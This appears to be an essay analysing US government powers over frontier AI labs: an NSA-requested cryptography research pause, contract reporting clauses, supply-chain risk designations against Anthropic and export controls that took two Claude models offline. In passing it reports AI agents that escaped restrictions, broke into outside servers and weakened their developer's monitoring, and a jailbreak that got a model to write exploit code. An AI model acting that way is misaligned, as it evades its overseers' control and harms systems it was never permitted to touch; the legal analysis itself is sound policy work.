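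The companies have confirmed only part of this. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement doesn't mention a pause or a request for one, but it endorses a remark by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection to a pause.

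The NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the labs against foreign spies who target their models, research and people (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This does not quite deny that it asked for a pause in one field. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, the agency did not say whether it had asked. Altman came closest to confirming the request on the record when he told a podcast that who sees what in such research is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make".

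The pause probably happened, since several outlets reported it independently and nobody has flatly denied it. Its scope is less certain. Anthropic recently published papers on lattice cryptography, a different family of methods, so the request either did not cover that work or allowed the company to publish results it already had.

Whether the pause was wise depends largely on how far ahead the American labs are. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The case for a pause is stronger if it only has to last until banks and browsers have moved to newer encryption, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving even their own systems until the first half of 2027.

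### The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977–81

The NSA has tried something similar before. Until the mid-1970s, it was almost alone in working on cryptography in the United States. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and university researchers took up the subject.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was sponsoring a conference on information theory. He warned that presenting cryptography papers to an international audience might break arms export rules. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative, but the letter led researchers at MIT to delay mailing copies of their paper on RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods. Hellman, a professor at Stanford, presented his students'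 work himself because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House science adviser that the threatened use of arms-export rules to stop cryptographers from publishing would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place.

By then the NSA had turned to a different law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed. Disclosing the invention is punishable by up to two years in prison. Inventors who obey the order can claim compensation.

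In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device. He could not lawfully discuss his research with colleagues who had no permission to hear it. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received an order that spring for a cheap voice scrambler that he and three partners had designed for ordinary radio users. He also went to the press, but he had no university to support him, and his order was not lifted until October.

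Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion, arguing in public that open research could damage national security and asking for talks with the universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents them, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The agency had wanted a statute that would let it block publication, but in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Researchers could send manuscripts to the NSA, which would explain any changes it wanted, and they would be free to ignore it. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research.

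Only some researchers submitted their papers. Open research in the field kept growing, and the compromise lasted largely because it required so little of researchers.

Secrecy is also hard to impose on foreigners. In January 1987, the Army had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity, which three Israelis at the Weizmann Institute had invented and already described at conferences. The Patent Office withdrew the order within days. The NSA's reported plan for clearances would face the same difficulty, since the labs employ foreign experts all over the world.

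The Invention Secrecy Act would give officials little power over an AI lab today. The process starts with a patent application, and a company that keeps a discovery to itself never has to file one. A secrecy order would forbid disclosure, but it would not stop anyone from running a model to look for another weakness.

The 2026 request also goes further than the 1981 system. A first look at significant results resembles the old voluntary review, but a pause stops the research before there are results to review. The NSA has probably found it easier to get agreement to a pause because it needs to persuade three companies rather than hundreds of professors whose careers depend on publishing. The companies also have other business with the government and, in this case, good reasons of their own to keep their methods secret.

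### When a request becomes an order

VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead October's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". The force brings together people with different legal powers. One member, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, made the threat of export controls that The Information reported.

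The Supreme Court has twice dealt with officials who used threats to get what they could not lawfully order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to check what the distributors had done. The commission could not ban or punish anything itself, but the Court held that its conduct was censorship because people do not lightly ignore thinly veiled threats from public officers.

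In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it. By its account, she hinted to Lloyd's executives that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. Officials may criticise and persuade forcefully, but they violate the First Amendment if a reasonable person would take their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

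Most of these points count against Michael's remarks. He named the consequence, which BIS had imposed on Anthropic four months earlier. He doesn't run export controls, but the Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute anyone either, and he sits on a presidential task force with people who can act. A lab that received a request from that group after the interview could reasonably take it as a threat.

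The harder question is whether the threat was aimed at speech. Officials who want a lab to submit a model for testing, or to delay a commercial service that helps people hack, can say they are regulating a dangerous product. Michael's warning, as reported, concerned cooperation in general and did not single out anything a company had said or wanted to publish. A First Amendment claim on those facts would probably be hard to win.

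The encryption pause is different because a mathematical proof is clearly speech once someone wants to publish it. If an official threatened export controls to stop a lab from publishing a proof, the lab would have a strong First Amendment claim. Its claim would be weaker for research it only wanted to carry out, since courts have never settled how far the First Amendment protects research itself. No public evidence links Michael's threat to the NSA's request.

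Trump's disclaimer of licensing would not help a lab much, because under another clause the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company therefore could not sue merely because a voluntary scheme had stopped being voluntary. Damages are also hard to win. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

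Outsiders would find it even harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, because they had not shown that the government, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A foreign cryptographer at one of the labs would face a similar problem if managers said the pause was their own decision.

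That leaves the labs to sue over a request, but they have little reason to while they depend on the government's goodwill. Anthropic is willing to sue, and has already taken the Pentagon to court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. But a designation is a formal decision that a judge can review and suspend, whereas a judge would have very little to examine if a lab agreed to a voluntary delay after an unrecorded phone call.

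## Contracts, clearances and supply-chain bans: powers over a supplier

A lab that sells to the Pentagon takes on duties that other AI companies don't have. Officials don't need a statute that mentions AI to impose these duties, because the lab accepts them when it signs the contract. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it will deal. Agencies can also end most contracts "for convenience", without showing that the supplier did anything wrong, though they must pay for work already done.

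In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI labs: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The 72-hour reporting clause

Clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's procurement rules, the DFARS, protects "covered defense information", roughly the sensitive but unclassified material that the Pentagon gives a contractor or that the contractor produces for it. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting this information, or a system that holds it, must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must also keep images of the affected machines for at least 90 days and submit any malicious software it isolates. If the Pentagon asks, the contractor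 must provide any further information or equipment needed for forensic analysis. Few other rules let defence officials examine a private company's computers without a warrant.

A model's misbehaviour can count as a cyber incident. The clause defines one as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise a system or could harm it or its data. This would cover an agent that got around its restrictions and broke into a server, because the definition doesn't require a human attacker, an outsider or bad intent. It would not cover a model that lied to an engineer or gave dangerous advice.

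But a Pentagon supplier has to report an incident only if the incident affects a system holding covered defence information or disrupts support that a contract lists as operationally critical. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own research systems, but a research cluster probably holds no such information. The Medicare breach would not have counted either, because the server belonged to the Australian government. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are a closer case. If they had done so on a system with Pentagon data, and the change might have exposed or altered that data, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

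The Pentagon can leave the clause out when it buys only off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include an ordinary chatbot subscription. Anthropic's 2025 deal was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the normal procurement rules. A separate regulation, 32 CFR part 236, requires the Pentagon to include the reporting duty in these agreements too if the company's systems hold covered defence information.

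The Pentagon could close much of this gap by asking each AI supplier to agree in its contract to report any serious loss of control, including in research systems unrelated to defence. This would require the supplier's consent but no new statute.

### Cleared facilities

Classified work requires a facility clearance under 32 CFR part 117. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The company's most senior manager and main security officials need personal clearances, and DCSA checks whether foreigners own or influence the business. It also periodically inspects the company's security programme.

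A cleared company must immediately report a cyber incident on a classified system. The definition of a cyber incident again does not require a human attacker. Pentagon staff may examine the company's equipment, but only as far as needed to learn whether defence information has left the system.

Part 117 also requires the company to report adverse information about cleared employees and run a programme to detect insider threats. An AI agent with its own account on a classified system is more like an insider than a hacker, but the rules define insiders as cleared personnel. The company would therefore have to report the agent's behaviour only if it counted as a cyber incident or a loss of classified information.

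If a company breaks the rules, DCSA can suspend its clearance by declaring it invalid. The company then generally can't take on new classified work until it fixes the problem. If it doesn't, DCSA can revoke the clearance. Lower courts have mostly stayed out of clearance disputes since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about one employee in which the Supreme Court held that a review board could not reconsider the merits of a clearance decision.

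The Pentagon has much more direct control over the copies of a model on its own networks. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. If such a copy misbehaved, officials and their contractors could switch it off themselves.

### Kaspersky and the two exclusion statutes

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and officials feared that Russian intelligence would exploit that access with or without Kaspersky's help. Agencies had 30 days to find the software and 90 days to start removing it. The department let Kaspersky respond in writing before making a final decision in December. Congress then banned the company's products from the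 whole federal government, starting in October 2018.

Kaspersky sued, arguing among other things that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in November 2018, holding that Congress was protecting federal computers rather than punishing Kaspersky, which could still sell to private customers. Kaspersky did so until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned its American sales under separate rules on technology from foreign adversaries.

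A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding under one of two statutes that allow the US government to exclude a risky supplier. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2011 gave this power to the Pentagon. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, passed in December 2018, gave a similar power to every agency.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
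| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Procedure | Consult procurement officials, obtain an intelligence official's risk assessment, explain the decision to Congress | Notify the supplier and hear its response, unless an urgent national security interest justifies doing so afterwards |
| What the agency can exclude | The supplier's products from the Pentagon's national security systems, including items contractors buy for those systems | The supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for work on them |
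| Court review | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, or maliciously add an unwanted function. Section 4713 uses similar words but also covers the risk that someone may extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate AI's surveillance capabilities. He and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded draft wording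 for three months.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination later, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice under both statutes on 4 March. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

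Anthropic sued in San Francisco over section 3252 and the wider ban, and in the D.C. Circuit over section 4713. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco soon suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit was unwilling to manage the military's AI supply during a war in order to prevent what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

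### The San Francisco judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already on Pentagon systems, but still feared that the company might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

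The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. The intelligence under secretary was supposed to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but there was no discussion of them in the record. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin took as further evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

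Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means.

The best short case against the judgment is *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government. Thayer argues that the judgment undervalued the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason for a designation, except where Claude is built into another contractor's product and the Pentagon can't remove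 it simply by not buying from Anthropic. The government made this argument to Lin, but Michael's memo hadn't mentioned it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing operation abroad. The majority thought this gave the Pentagon ample reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed.

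The majority also had to show that these facts met the definition of supply-chain risk. It read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so neither word required a bad motive. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", in the words of the opinion quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, calls the ruling a troubling precedent for contractors.

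Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She argued that Congress wrote the statute to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert a product by deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable is not just a possible manipulator but a certain one. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

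Henderson has the better argument about the text. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it most naturally means something similar. If it covered any skilful arrangement of how a product works, it would apply to every software company, and most of them also limit the product's use in the licence.

The majority found that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but had not caused the exclusion. The Pentagon had kept expanding its relationship with Anthropic even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. Talks also continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority also held that prompt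 notice and a later chance to object satisfied due process. Henderson didn't decide the constitutional questions.

### How both rulings can stand

Much of the conflict disappears when the statutes are considered separately. Under section 3252, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary", a word that section 4713 doesn't contain. She was also enforcing section 3252's procedure, while section 4713 lets an agency act before hearing from the supplier if the need is urgent. She also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which were much harder to defend than a decision about the Pentagon's own purchases.

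The courts still disagree about motive, with Lin seeing punishment for criticism and the majority seeing a failed negotiation in the same few weeks of events. The majority is right that the timing fits a contract dispute. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation, and a buyer who only dislikes a contract term doesn't usually forbid other companies to trade with the seller.

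Neither court can overrule the other, since appeals from San Francisco go to the Ninth Circuit. The section 4713 exclusion therefore remains in force, keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to defence contractors for unrelated work. Michael was at least partly right when he insisted in early September, after Lin's judgment, that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

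On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

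The outcome matters for a lab that has lost control of a system. On Henderson's reading, neither statute would apply unless somebody meant harm, because an AI model that escapes by itself is neither an adversary nor, in ordinary legal usage, a person. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could rely on the developer's conduct in training and supplying an unreliable model, whatever the developer intended. Katsas seemed to reason this way at the May hearing, when he said that, leaving aside the fear of a kill switch, the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). But every frontier model is unpredictable to some degree, so that reasoning could justify excluding any lab.

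### What a ban leaves running

These powers take effect slowly. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon chose a designation over milder measures because it had to act quickly, yet the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth had announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Such a long phase-out may be sensible when the concern is a supplier's future reliability, but it would be useless against a system already breaking into other computers.

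A ban can still cost a supplier a lot of money. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The threat of such a loss might persuade managers to delay a release or accept an inspection, but it can't help them if they already want to stop a system and don't know how.

Once the Pentagon stops buying from a lab and the lab no longer holds Pentagon data, officials also lose some of the ways they would learn about the next incident. The 72-hour reports and forensic examinations depend on a contract, and inspections depend on a clearance that a company needs only for classified work.

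Above all, a purchase ban does not stop a supplier from developing new models. Anthropic announced Mythos about a month after the designation. Even if Lin had upheld every measure before her, Anthropic could have kept training models and running them for customers with no government ties. When officials wanted two of its models off the market in June, they used export controls.

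## Export licences: the order that took two Claude models offline

Export law applies to a company's products no matter who buys them, so it can bind a lab that has never sold anything to the government. It also works quickly. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, and within hours none of its customers could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5.

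### From release to reversal

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

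Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, as Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

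Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reprinted Bloomberg's report. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited laws about foreign military intelligence but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

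The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw.

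Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that officials and the company then held daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 therefore came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of partners but not the general public.

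On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. His letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

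Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Such access is voluntary under Trump's June order, but Anthropic made these new promises while negotiating the return of the two models.

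### How serious the flaw was

The public learned the government's case mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. According to Sacks, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after the company refused.

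Anthropic described a much less serious problem on 12 June. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. By the end of the month, the company had tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

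These tests are the most specific public evidence on the question. If a small, older model could do the same work, switching off Fable took little away from attackers. But a trick that works on easy flaws might also work on harder ones, and outsiders can only rely on Anthropic's statement that this one exposed nothing more dangerous.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers offered little support for the order, unless they held a different view on 12 June.

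It is still unclear what officials asked for before they sent the letter. Neither of Anthropic's two statements addresses Sacks's claim that it refused to fix or withdraw Fable, and the first called the episode a misunderstanding. A government has much better grounds for an order when a lab knows of a dangerous flaw and won't fix it than when the lab first learns of the flaw from the order.

### How the letter worked in law

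Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally checks its product and the destination against published lists and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the applications.

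Commerce can bypass these lists by sending an is-informed letter to a single company, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Kessler testified that BIS doesn't need the other departments' formal approval for a letter, and that this one had no interagency review.

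The letter could cover people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco reads a controlled chip design at work, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats this as an export to Canada by the engineer's employer. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees.

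Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One was *Title 50 § 4817* of the U.S. Code, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence, but it covers only technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. The letter came three days after the models' release, which left no time for a comment period, so Commerce would have to point to an earlier identification of some wider category of AI.

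Commerce also cannot use § 4817 to restrict certain exports that Congress protected in IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, including "informational materials" such as books and films. This limit applies to any control imposed under § 4817, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as one that IEEPA has and the export regulations lack. A court might therefore have to decide whether a model's answers are more like a book or the work of a machine.

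The other provision was BIS's regulation on military intelligence, *§ 744.22*. It lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or a few other countries. BIS then reviews licence applications with a presumption of refusal.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this fear, but says that using these grounds against every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. The best defence of such a broad order is that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name, and Anthropic couldn't tell its customers' nationalities. That defence is much less convincing for a British engineer whom Anthropic has vetted and employs.

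### Whether using a model is an export

Neither provision lets Commerce control a model that nobody exports or transfers. The ban on foreign users therefore depends on three premises: the model is controlled technology, using it over the internet releases that technology to the user, and such a release is an export.

**The model is controlled technology.** The export statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Model weights fit this best, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". A Biden administration rule of January 2025 put weights on the control list, but Trump's BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never done this and that the letter doesn't identify any item for which the models are necessary.

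The Harvard essay adds that Anthropic could have invoked an exemption for widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak insofar as the order concerned the weights, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable could not download them.

The weakest premise is that **using the model releases the technology**. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. According to the Harvard essay, BIS said when it revised its rules in 2016 that "potential access" to technology was not a release.

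BIS had also told companies for years that online services were mostly outside its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the regulations, and that providers didn't have to ask their customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that no software is exported when foreign customers run a program on an American server without downloading it. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", a caveat the government could rely on.

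It could also argue from distillation, in which a rival lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good reply for foreigners inside the United States, but it helps less for users abroad, because sending a program out of the country is an ordinary export, whatever form the code is in.

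**A release is an export.** The government's argument is stronger on this point. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, and the Harvard essay accepts that Congress appears to have ratified BIS's power to make that rule. Sending technology to a user abroad is an export in the everyday sense. But when someone in Paris uses Fable, its weights stay on the servers and only the answer goes to France.

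Rozenshtein bases the argument on those answers. If Fable tells a foreign user how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, the answer may be "information necessary" to develop a controlled item. The company would then have exported technology by sending the answer, and nobody would need to show that the user received the model. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models rather than particular answers, and that answers a model hasn't yet written are only potential access.

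The two accounts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, but thinks it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. On his view, Commerce would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend largely on how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. His argument supports an order against specific kinds of output well, but only weakly supports one that also stopped a foreign user from asking Fable for help with a spreadsheet.

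Congress has considered giving BIS clearer power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using the cloud to rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

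Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power. The bill is weak evidence of that, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes write a power into law only to remove doubt that it exists. The bill would also leave part of the dispute open, because BIS would no longer need to call remote use a release but would still have to show that the model was an item under its control.

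### A challenge without a ruling

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains their twelve questions. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. They also wanted to know whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what it would take to lift the order.

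In testimony a month later, Kessler addressed only some of this. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path set out in Trump's June order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable was protected informational material. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company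 building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export. A suit over another short order could end the same way. A company that loses its main product has a strong reason to settle within days, and once it does, its customers have little left to sue over.

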